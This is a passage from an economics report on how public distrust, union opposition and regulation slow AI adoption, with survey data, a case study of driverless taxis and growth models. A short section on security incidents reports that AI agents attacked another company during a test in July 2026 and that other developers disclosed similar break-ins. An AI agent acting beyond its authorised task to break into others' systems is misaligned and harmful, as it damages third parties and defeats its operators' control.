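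Consultation probably speeds adoption when workers can keep their jobs or share the gains, and slows it when they expect neither. Shipping containers, for example, replaced most of the work of loading cargo by hand, but the remaining American dockworkers have received part of the savings for more than 60 years. In 1960, an arbitration board ordered employers in the port of New York to pay between 35 cents and $1 a ton on containers that other workers had packed or unpacked away from the docks. The current contract still includes two such charges of $1 a ton each to supplement dockworkers' wages.

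## Public distrust of AI

People whose jobs are safe can also delay AI through what they buy and how they vote. Many of them use it. More than a billion people use AI, and ChatGPT alone has reached a billion monthly users, according to an estimate in Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, though the wording of the question changed slightly. Yet 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

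Many people use AI but distrust it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% of Americans had used AI to research something they were curious about, and 76% thought they could trust its information only some of the time or hardly ever, so at least 27% must be in both groups.

People can use AI regularly and still distrust it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe, where a mistake would matter little, may still not want it to diagnose a lump. People who worry about what AI will do to society also have little reason to stop using it, since one person's refusal changes nothing. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found in August 2026 that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, about the same as among all Americans.

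### What people distrust

Surveys that report "distrust of AI" may be measuring doubts about the tool, the companies that make it, or its effect on society. The table shows Americans' recent answers to questions about each.

| Subject | Question | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | How often can you trust information generated by AI? (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | 21% most or almost all of the time | 76% only some of the time or hardly ever |
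| Its makers | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? (Quinnipiac, September 2026) | 24% some or a lot | 74% not so much or not at all |
| Daily life | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? (Quinnipiac, September 2026) | 34% more good | 53% more harm |
| Society | Will AI's impact over the next 20 years be positive or negative? (Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026) | 16% positive | 40% negative |

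Better AI products should reduce doubts about the tools themselves, but they may do little to increase trust in AI companies, which would become more powerful if their products improved. Fears about AI's effects on society are more likely to affect how people vote than what they buy.

In its best-known question on AI, Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited". In June 2026, 37% of Americans chose the last answer and only 9% were mainly excited. The question does not mention trust. A concerned person might be thinking of lost jobs, fake videos or a child's homework, and only some of those worries would stop anyone from using AI for bookkeeping.

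Americans are unusually worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports a 2025 survey of 25 countries. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were mainly excited. About half were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 19% in India and 16% in South Korea, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Trust in one's own country to regulate AI effectively varied even more. It was 89% in India, 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. Indian opinion may be less settled than these figures suggest, since only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI.

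People who worry less about AI's effect on society can worry more about their own jobs. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that in Denmark, and especially in India, people who actively used AI at work thought it was less dangerous to society than other workers did, but more likely to automate their own jobs.

### How distrust delays adoption

Public distrust could delay AI's economic effects most directly by leading customers to decline AI services. Quinnipiac asked Americans in March who should read their medical scans if an AI tool were proven to be more accurate than a human. Only 3% wanted to rely on the AI alone, 14% wanted a human alone, and 81% wanted both. Suppose a radiologist's reading costs a hospital $40 and the AI's costs $2. The hospital would save $38 on each scan read by the AI alone, but spend an extra $2 on each scan read by both. The question did not mention price, and some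 of the 81% might choose differently if an AI-only reading were much cheaper for them.

Organisations may also delay using AI to protect their reputation, even if no customer has complained. Suppose an accounting firm makes $500 a year from each of 1,000 clients, and replacing staff with AI would add $50 per client. The firm would be worse off if more than 90 clients left. A firm that doesn't know how its clients would react might reasonably wait for a competitor to try it first. But if competitors use AI to cut their prices, a firm that keeps its human staff may lose clients too.

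Individual professionals face a similar risk. In the four studies in *A Costly Co-Pilot?*, with 1,219 participants in three countries, people thought someone who used AI for a task had a worse moral character than someone who did it unaided. James Riley of Harvard Business School warns that in some industries, doing the work faster and cheaper can make customers value it less, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*. However, firms worried about their reputation may use AI quietly instead of avoiding it. In the March Quinnipiac survey, 76% of Americans said businesses were not open enough about their use of AI.

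Third, distrust could delay AI's economic effects through voters who want more regulation. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up six points since December 2025, and only 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents wanted more. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll in which about eight in ten respondents wanted the government to make protecting the country's workers a high priority.

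Support for regulation extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents in all seven countries tended to agree that AI requires regulation. They also chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation. This preference was weaker in India, and in China it could have been due to chance.

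These voters might not demand the rules that would most delay AI workers. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents showed no clear preference between government rules and company self-regulation for AI in the workplace. Voters who want safety standards also may not want the law to reserve jobs for people. Navigator found that Americans still considered AI less urgent than inflation and the economy, so legislators who ignore their views on AI may not lose many votes.

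Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant differences in support for regulation between occupations. Such opinion is widespread but poorly organised, like the interests of the buyers in the earlier example of the 10,000 workers. It probably matters most when a union or profession with money and members is already campaigning for a restriction and can cite polls showing public support.

### Performance and principle

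How long distrust lasts depends partly on whether people object to AI's mistakes or to AI doing the job at all. Simon Friis and James Riley tried to separate these objections in *Performance or Principle* (2025), which Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, with each person rating ten picked at random.

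Participants read a short description of each job and said whether AI, with its current capabilities, should help workers with the core tasks or do those tasks in their place. They then answered again after imagining an AI that outperformed people in those tasks at much lower cost. For 30% of occupations (about 280), a majority supported full automation with current AI, and this rose to 58% (about 550) with the better and cheaper AI.

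Friis and Riley also measured moral objections. They asked participants to respond to seven statements, such as that a job should stay off-limits to machines "no matter how advanced AI becomes", and used the answers to give each occupation a repugnance score from 1 to 7. As Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) explain in *Morally Repugnant AI?*, an occupation counted as morally repugnant to automate only if its score was above the midpoint of 4 by more than chance could explain. About 12% of occupations, or roughly 110, met this standard. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists the highest and lowest scores.

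| Highest repugnance | Score | Lowest repugnance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

If the 12% and the 58% do not overlap, the remaining 30% of occupations fall into neither group. Most people would not support automating those jobs even with a better and cheaper AI, though they do not clearly find it repugnant. Some may worry about unemployment, which neither better performance nor lower cost would address. The study therefore suggests that, across occupations, the main objection is more often performance than principle, but in this large group the objection is unclear.

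The 12% of occupations could also make up more or less than 12% of the economy, because the study counts every occupation equally. Occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay more, so their share of wages may be larger than their share of occupations. Each occupation received about 25 ratings, so measured support for any single one could easily be 20 percentage points too high or too low.

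When people object mainly to AI's performance, their distrust should fade as AI improves, but only if they notice the improvement. Quinnipiac found that trust in AI's information barely changed between April 2025 and March 2026, although the systems improved a great deal. In its 2026 survey with Bentley University, Gallup asked whether AI performed various tasks better or worse than people. The share answering "better" had risen only for help with homework, from 26% to 29%. Friis and Riley told participants to assume that the AI was better, but a company selling a real AI worker has to convince people that it is.

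*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, found much more stubborn opposition. The study asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, and the share who opposed a use outright ranged from 6% to 44%. According to a summary in the paper, most opponents said they would not change their minds even if AI proved safe and beneficial. Opponents usually gave practical reasons for their views, but a company that fixed the faults they complained about might still win over few of them.

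The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because one counts occupations and the other counts people. If 44% of people oppose a use of AI and just over half of them will never accept it, these permanent opponents make up about 22% of the public, and the other 78% could still form a majority in favour. Some of the people counted as permanent opponents may have doubted that anyone could prove AI safe, in which case their objection is partly about performance.

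Majority support matters for passing a law, but a company can start selling a product with far fewer supporters. If only one in five people were willing to see an AI therapist, the market would still be very large. If a fifth of the public insisted on seeing a human, they could keep human therapists in business for decades without preventing anyone else from using AI.

### Stated refusals and actual choices

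Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also tested whether moral objections predict behaviour. They invited earlier participants back, some of them 573 days later, for a task in which using AI could benefit them. People whose earlier moral opposition was one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less. Stated opposition therefore helps to predict who will avoid AI, even when they could gain from using it, though many of the people who avoided it more than others still used it sometimes.

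Real customers can react even more strongly. In a 2019 experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues, more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. The chatbot sold as much as experienced salespeople when it did not disclose that it was a chatbot, but sales fell by almost 80% when it disclosed this at the start of the call. The chatbot's performance had not changed, so customers were reacting to knowing that they were talking to a machine. But they lost little by hanging up on a sales call, and chatbots were less familiar in 2019 than they are now.

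Job applicants made the opposite choice in a more recent experiment. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, some of whom could choose between a human interviewer and an AI one. Of those given the choice, 78% chose the AI. Yet 80% of Americans said in a Quinnipiac poll that they would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program supervised them. Working for an AI is a much bigger commitment than being interviewed by one, and human recruiters still made the hiring decisions in the experiment. Even so, predictions of the applicants' choices based on opinion surveys would probably have been badly wrong.

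Stated support for AI can be as poor a guide to behaviour as stated opposition. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked American workers which of their tasks they would like AI to automate. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of the chatbot Claude in the winter of 2024–25. Those workers may have lacked access or suitable software, and programmers used Claude unusually heavily at the time.

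Experience with AI seems to make people more comfortable with particular uses of it. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses. People with more experience of AI were more accepting, although they may have tried it because they already approved of it. The researchers could also predict how acceptable a use was from whether people thought it risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to make it harder to hold someone accountable.

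Young Americans have grown more worried about AI despite their experience with it. In 2021, 31% of adults under 30 were mainly concerned about it, the lowest share of any age group. By 2026 the share had risen to 55%, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT. Young people may fear what AI will do to their first job because they find it useful for an essay or a spreadsheet.

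Distrust probably delays AI most where the stakes are high and customers have a good human alternative. It matters less where people use AI in private or where the alternative is no service. One in ten Americans already uses chatbots for emotional support, even though therapy is among the jobs the public most wants to reserve for humans.

### The security incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, which led to California's lawsuit. Other developers disclosed similar break-ins over the summer. If accidents turn the public against AI, opinion should have worsened by the autumn.

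There is little sign that these incidents increased public distrust of AI. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. When the poll repeated the question in September, 53% said so, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The share who thought AI was developing too fast also looks stable. Gottfried and colleagues found 63% in February, and Ortutay and Sanders reported 64% in October, though the two surveys offered different answer options. By contrast, the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 percentage points between April 2025 and March 2026, before any of these incidents.

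Polling could have missed an effect of the incidents. A question about daily life may not capture fear of a cyberattack on a distant company, and anger in July might have faded by late September. The September survey found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but there is no comparable figure from before the summer. Demand for regulation did rise between December 2025 and October 2026. The incidents may have contributed, but so may rising worry about jobs or the election campaign.

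The incidents also harmed companies and did not affect most people's lives. An accident that killed members of the public, as some crashes involving driverless cars have, might have a larger effect. An accident can change policy without changing average opinion if it gives people who were already worried a reason to press for action. Navigator found that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority.

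### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

Distrust can quickly lead to restrictions when one public body decides for many users. In September 2026, the two largest American school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students.

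The bans came in an area where the public is especially doubtful about AI. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 64% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier. For health care, the figure was 45%. This suggests that the districts could restrict AI without much risk of a public backlash. It does not prove that they were following public opinion, since teachers and officials had seen for themselves how chatbots affected schoolwork.

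The evidence on learning gives some support for caution, but it doesn't clearly support a complete ban. A Stanford review, which Education Week described in November 2026, found that only 52 of 1,686 studies could separate cause from effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A ban prevents both uses in class, but students with a phone can still have a chatbot write their homework at home.

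The two decisions cut off companies that sell AI tutors from a very large number of potential users at once. The immediate effect on the wider economy is likely to be small, because students do little of its work. A long ban could matter more if it left school leavers less able to use AI in their first jobs, but most of them would have many chances to learn elsewhere.

### When distrust is reasonable

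Distrust is a sensible response to a product that makes serious mistakes. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), Americans explained in their own words why they considered AI unsafe. Their main reasons included inaccurate information, misuse by criminals and others, and a lack of control and regulation. Chatbots have given inaccurate information to users, including the lawyers in the Avianca case.

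A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to insist on a human check. Let p be the chance that the AI makes a serious error, L the loss if nobody notices it, d the chance that a human reviewer would catch it, and c the cost of the review. The check is worth paying for if

p × d × L > c

Suppose an AI prepares tax returns with a 1% chance of an error that costs the customer $5,000, and an accountant who charges $30 would catch 90% of such errors. The check prevents an average loss of $45, so it makes financial sense for the customer to demand it. If a better system cuts the error rate to 0.2%, the check prevents an average loss of only $9 and is no longer worth $30. Even at the original error rate, the check would not be worth $30 if the accountant caught only half of the errors, because it would prevent an average loss of $25.

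The 81% of Americans who wanted both an AI and a human to read their scans may be assuming that the human would catch the AI's mistakes, but the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment were no more accurate on average when they could see the AI's predictions. If the AI were better than most radiologists, patients who insisted on a human making the final decision could be paying more for a less accurate diagnosis.

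Customers rarely know the error rate, and they have good reason to doubt a seller's figure. The sepsis tool described earlier had looked accurate in its maker's tests. Independent tests would give people better evidence, and the public seems to want them. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. If customers still refused a service after such tests had shown it to be safer than a person, they would be acting on habit, principle or a preference for human company, and improving the AI further would probably not persuade them.

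## Driverless vehicles: regulation, labour opposition and distrust in one industry

Driverless taxis use AI to do a human driver's job. They have carried paying passengers since 2020, and independent researchers have compared their safety with that of human drivers. They have also faced restrictive laws, union campaigns and wary customers. Because the same vehicles operate under different rules in different American cities, researchers have an unusually good chance to separate the delays caused by this resistance from those caused by the technology's limits.

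### From Phoenix to 14 cities

Google began developing self-driving cars in 2009, in a project that later became Waymo. In December 2018 Waymo started charging for rides in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, but most of its cars still had a person behind the wheel. It opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020.

The delay over those 11 years was mostly technical. Phoenix has wide roads and little rain, and in early 2018 Arizona's governor allowed cars to drive with nobody at the wheel. Other companies also underestimated the problem. In 2016 Ford promised a driverless taxi without a steering wheel by 2021, but in 2022 it closed the company developing the technology.

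Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began charging for driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco in June 2022. In August 2023 state regulators let Cruise and Waymo sell rides throughout the city at any hour, despite city officials' objections that the cars got in the way of fire engines.

Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 100,000 in August 2024. By June 2026 it was giving more than 500,000 a week in ten cities (Popa, 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*). Waymo added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing the total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drove nearly half of their miles there without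 a passenger.

Waymo's fleet grew from 700 vehicles in early 2025 to about 4,000 in September 2026 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*). The company reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Driverless vehicles made up less than 1% of American ride-hailing in 2025, and the investment bank Goldman Sachs expects their share to reach about 8% by 2030.

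### Reasons for the pauses and refusals

| Event | Could the vehicle do the job? | Who or what stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo keeps people at the wheel in Phoenix, 2018–20 | Not reliably | The company |
| Cruise loses its California permits, October 2023 | Usually, but it handled a rare collision badly | State regulators |
| Waymo suspends service in San Francisco during a power cut, December 2025 | Not with so many traffic lights out | The company, after its cars blocked streets |
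| California keeps driverless heavy trucks off its roads until April 2026 | On some motorway routes, at least recently | State rules, which the Teamsters union wanted to keep strict |
| New York's governor drops a plan to allow driverless taxis, February 2026 | Probably in mild weather; less clear in snow | State law, with unions and some legislators against changing it |
| Massachusetts' governor drops a similar plan, spring 2026 | As in New York | The governor's office, after unions objected |
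| Minneapolis council requires a person in every driverless taxi, autumn 2026 | Unproven there, since Waymo was still testing with drivers | Nobody yet, because the mayor vetoed the rule |

The early pauses had mainly technical causes, while most of the recent refusals were political. Such a shift is to be expected as a technology improves, because people have little reason to campaign against a taxi that still needs a driver.

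Residents' objections have rarely stopped a service by themselves. Brookings' *Putting on the brakes* describes how people attacked and vandalised Waymo's vehicles in the Phoenix area during the service's early years, but Waymo continued to expand there. In San Francisco, city officials had little power over the service because the state issued the permits.

### The Cruise accident

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but still hit her. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and made the taxi pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

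California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had not shown officials the footage of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide. In 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business that December, citing the cost and growing competition.

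Waymo kept its permits, and five months after the accident California let it expand to Los Angeles despite opposition from local officials. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road near Phoenix. The governor suspended Uber's tests, but Waymo continued its own. In both states, regulators punished only the company that had the accident.

A serious accident may therefore delay the company responsible more than the industry as a whole, as long as a competitor has a better record. This might not hold if most companies used the same AI model, because their products would have the same faults.

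### How safe the vehicles are

Regulators can now compare the crash records of driverless taxis and human drivers. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with no one at the wheel and 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places and years. The researchers counted crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would report them to the police.

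Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than the roughly 200 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small.

The study's comparison is uncertain because researchers had to judge from written descriptions which of Waymo's crashes a person would have reported, whereas the human figures came from police reports. The study also covers too few miles to compare deaths. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash for every 100 million miles, so even an average human driver would probably have none in 50 million.

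Crash rates also don't capture some kinds of bad driving. Jefferson (2026) reports in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* that Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses in Austin, and that federal regulators were investigating after one struck a child near a school in California. Such failures give a city good reason to demand fixes, but they do not show that the taxis are more dangerous overall than the drivers they replace.

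### The Teamsters and the human operator

The Teamsters union, which represents many American truck and delivery drivers, has campaigned for laws requiring a trained person in driverless vehicles. It argues that such laws protect both safety and jobs. The industry replies that driverless trucks could save lives and relieve a shortage of drivers (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). Without federal rules, the two sides have fought state by state.

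California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required heavy driverless trucks to have a person on board, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The state began to allow tests of such trucks in April 2026 (Herger, 2026, *US Drivers' Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation*). In August, Teamsters California sued the DMV, alleging that it had circumvented legal requirements (Teamsters California, 2026). The DMV nevertheless approved tests by two companies, Aurora and Kodiak (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). Newsom signed many of the unions' bills on workplace AI, so his vetoes suggest that a governor who generally cooperates with unions may still refuse to protect a particular job.

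The Teamsters also lost in Kentucky, where the legislature overrode the governor's veto in 2024 and legalised driverless vehicles, though the law required a person in the heaviest trucks until mid-2026. Texas has no such requirement, and Aurora began hauling freight there without a driver in May 2025. Within weeks, however, the truck's manufacturer, out of caution, asked Aurora to put someone back in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed, so the truck again carried a person, which the union had failed to secure through legislation.

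Requiring a human operator can remove most of the reason to use a driverless taxi. If the operator costs $20 an hour and the taxi completes two rides an hour, the rule adds $10 to every ride, and the company must still pay for the sensors and software. When Minneapolis considered such a rule, Waymo called it a "de facto ban", according to Rogelberg. The council passed it in autumn 2026, partly to protect thousands of ride-hailing jobs. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, and supporters won only seven of the nine votes they needed to override him, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

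Having a person in the vehicle also may not make it much safer, because someone who rarely needs to act can find it hard to keep paying attention. The human operator in the Uber car in the 2018 accident was looking at a phone shortly before the crash.

### New York and Massachusetts

New York law requires a human driver to keep a hand on the steering wheel. The city let Waymo test its vehicles with drivers, but the permit expired in March 2026 (Khalifeh, 2026, *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City*). Tesla started offering driverless rides in six cities in Texas and Florida that September, but its cars in New York had people behind the wheel.

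Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed letting other cities in the state, such as Buffalo and Albany, opt into driverless trials. According to Jefferson, the companies would have paid $1 million to take part. Unions, safety campaigners and a drivers' group backed by Uber opposed the plan, and Hochul withdrew it in February 2026, before legislators formally considered it. Two legislators had introduced a bill to ban driverless taxis.

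Waymo spent about $1.1 million on lobbying in New York in the first half of 2026. Uber and a group it funded spent more than $15 million over the same period, mostly on a successful campaign to reduce insurance costs. Waymo could probably have done more to counter the unions. It has since funded a group of former officials and community leaders to argue its case.

In Massachusetts, Governor Maura Healey's office planned to legalise driverless taxis through an economic development bill. It dropped the provision after meeting union leaders, including some from the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers (Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). Voters had given these drivers the right to unionise only in November 2024. Drivers' unions were still campaigning against Waymo in October 2026, when they rallied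 in Cambridge (Petersen (2026), in *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*).

### How many years New York and Boston have lost

Neither New York nor Boston had a driverless taxi service by December 2026, six years and two months after Phoenix got one. That gap overstates the delay caused by regulation, labour opposition and distrust, because a car that can drive in Phoenix may not cope with Manhattan traffic or a Boston winter. Comparing cities with similar traffic and weather would give a better estimate.

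| City | What makes it comparable | Start of paid driverless rides | Lead over New York and Boston by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Little; it is warm, dry and spread out | October 2020 | About 6 years |
| San Francisco | Dense traffic, but no snow | June 2022, at night in part of the city | About 4½ years |
| Denver | Snowy winters, but less dense traffic | September 2026 | About 3 months |

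By this estimate, law and opposition have probably delayed driverless services in New York and Boston by between a few months and four and a half years so far. The low figure applies if Waymo could not have handled snow any sooner. But New York is the country's largest ride-hailing market, so a company allowed to operate there might have worked on winter driving earlier. The delay will keep growing for as long as the restrictions last.

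The lost years may have had little economic effect so far. Phoenix had just over 500 driverless taxis in September 2026, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). That is about one for every 10,000 people in the metropolitan area. At the same rate, New York City would have about 850. Even several times that number would have replaced few of the 180,000 drivers counted by the city's taxi commission. Phoenix has had supportive state rules throughout, so its fleet must be small mostly because of other limits, such as the cost of the vehicles and the time it takes to build them.

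### Willingness to ride

National surveys show little sign that Americans have warmed to driverless cars. An American Automobile Association survey, cited by Brookings, found that more than 70% of drivers would be too afraid to ride in one, up from about 60% in 2017. The association blamed publicity about accidents. Pew Research Center asked a different question in February 2026, and 71% of adults said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one, according to its *Most U.S. adults say they would be uncomfortable*. Gallup found that the share of respondents who thought driverless vehicles were the safest option fell from 18% in 2018 to 13% in 2026, the Miami Herald reports.

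In a UT Austin survey of 8,567 people, roughly 25% felt comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, compared with nearly 72% of those who had ridden in one. Some of this difference must come from who chooses to ride, since people who are afraid of driverless taxis are unlikely to order one.

Riding in a driverless car could change people's minds without yet changing national polls much. As of February 2026, only 5% of American adults said they had ridden in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). If a ride raised the share of these people who felt comfortable by 50 percentage points, the national figure would rise by only 2.5 points.

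Surveys of the same people before and after a local service began would be more informative. The closest substitute is a set of polls of different samples of San Francisco voters by GrowSF, a local political group that favours driverless taxis. Despite the Cruise accident, support rose from 44% in September 2023, shortly after regulators allowed round-the-clock service, to 67% in July 2025, a year after Waymo opened to everyone. Familiarity is a plausible reason, though Cruise's departure may also have helped by removing the company with the worse record.

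YouGov found that 78% of Americans would choose a human driver over a driverless taxi at the same price and convenience, but the rest could still be far more passengers than Waymo's current fleet can carry. Distrust has therefore probably delayed driverless taxis more through politics than through lost customers. Some of that distrust extends beyond safety. A University of California San Diego study, described in KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026), found that people also had doubts about the vehicles' effect on driving and delivery jobs.

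### From taxis to office work

A city can easily see driverless taxis and keep them off the road. They need permits and public streets, and they compete with local drivers, who can protest in large numbers at council meetings. AI bookkeeping software is harder to block. A firm in New York can buy it from a company in Texas without official approval, unless the work belongs to a licensed profession, and few people outside the firm would know.

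Software can also spread faster than driverless taxis once firms want it. Waymo has to build or buy each additional taxi and prepare for each new city, while a software company can serve another customer as soon as it has enough computing power. Permits and street-by-street preparation should therefore delay the use of AI in most office work less than they have delayed driverless taxis.

Proving that AI does office work well may be harder than proving that it drives safely. Researchers can compare a driverless taxi's crashes per mile with a human driver's, but there is no simple measure for a year of management decisions or legal advice. New York and Massachusetts did not change their laws despite the taxi figures, so weaker evidence about office work is unlikely to win over determined opponents.

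Office workers could also become better organised, so their low union membership today is a poor guide to how they would respond once AI began to replace many of them. The App Drivers Union helped to block driverless taxis in Massachusetts less than two years after its members won the right to unionise. However, its members had a common employer to bargain with and a visible competitor to oppose, unlike bookkeepers spread across thousands of firms.

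## How a delay enters models of growth

Software that does office work may spread faster than driverless taxis, but its effect on economic growth also depends on the kind of obstacle it meets. One obstacle may postpone the use of AI by three years, another may halve the speed at which it spreads, and a third may keep some work for people permanently. These obstacles can look similar at first but lead to very different levels of output 15 years later.

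### Starting later, spreading more slowly, stopping sooner

The logistic curve, the S-shaped path that new technologies often follow, gives the share of work that AI does in year t:

s(t) = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, the share that AI eventually reaches. The midpoint, m, is the year in which AI reaches half of that share, and b sets how fast use rises. Use takes 4.39/b years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling (4.39 is twice the natural logarithm of 9). This rise takes 5.5 years if b is 0.8, and 11 years if b is 0.4.

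Social friction can change the midpoint, speed or ceiling of adoption. New York's law requiring a driver to keep a hand on the wheel delays the midpoint for driverless taxis for as long as the law lasts. The American dockworkers' contract lowers the speed by requiring each terminal to negotiate separately over new software. Illinois's ban on AI therapy lowers the ceiling, and so do customers who will never accept an AI therapist.

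Suppose that without friction AI would eventually do 75% of the work, with a speed of 0.8 and a midpoint in year 5. The table shows AI's share of the work under different kinds of friction.

| | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | 38% | 74% | 75% |
| Start three years later (m = 8) | 6% | 62% | 75% |
| Half the speed (b = 0.4, m = 10) | 9% | 38% | 66% |
| Lower ceiling (K = 50%) | 25% | 49% | 50% |

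The slower curve reaches its midpoint in year 10 because AI starts from the same small share in year 0 and climbs at half the speed. In year 5, the late start and the slow climb give similar results. By year 10, the curve with the late start has nearly caught up with the undelayed one, while the slower curve is only halfway to its ceiling. The lower ceiling causes the smallest shortfall in year 5, but it is the only one of the three changes whose shortfall is permanent.

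### Reserved tasks as a bottleneck

The effect on output depends heavily on the work that AI does not do. Suppose laws, contracts or customs reserve a share f of all tasks for people, and AI does the rest. A standard formula for output is then

Y = [(1 − f)a^r + f h^r]^(1/r)

where a is the amount of AI work on each task open to AI, and h is the amount of human work on each reserved task. Before AI arrives, people do the same amount of work on every task, so a, h and output all equal 1.

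The number r equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below one, r is negative and the scarce input limits output. For example, a firm whose software sorts a million invoices a minute still cannot file its accounts until an accountant signs them.

With unlimited AI, the first term in the brackets vanishes, because a very large number raised to a negative power is almost zero. If h stays at 1, output can then rise to at most f^(1/r) times its original level. If all the displaced people move into reserved tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/f times as much human work, and the limit rises by the same factor.

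| Reserved share of tasks | r = −0.65 (elasticity 0.61): nobody moves | r = −0.65: everyone moves | r = −2 (elasticity 1/3): nobody moves | r = −2: everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.4 times | 34 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 10% | 35 times | about 350 times | 3.2 times | 32 times |

These limits are far above what a real economy would reach soon. In the case where the limit is 8.4, output would rise 3.8 times if there were ten times as much AI work on each open task, rather than an unlimited amount. The formula also leaves out capital, such as buildings, machines and power stations, which the economy would have to build as output grew.

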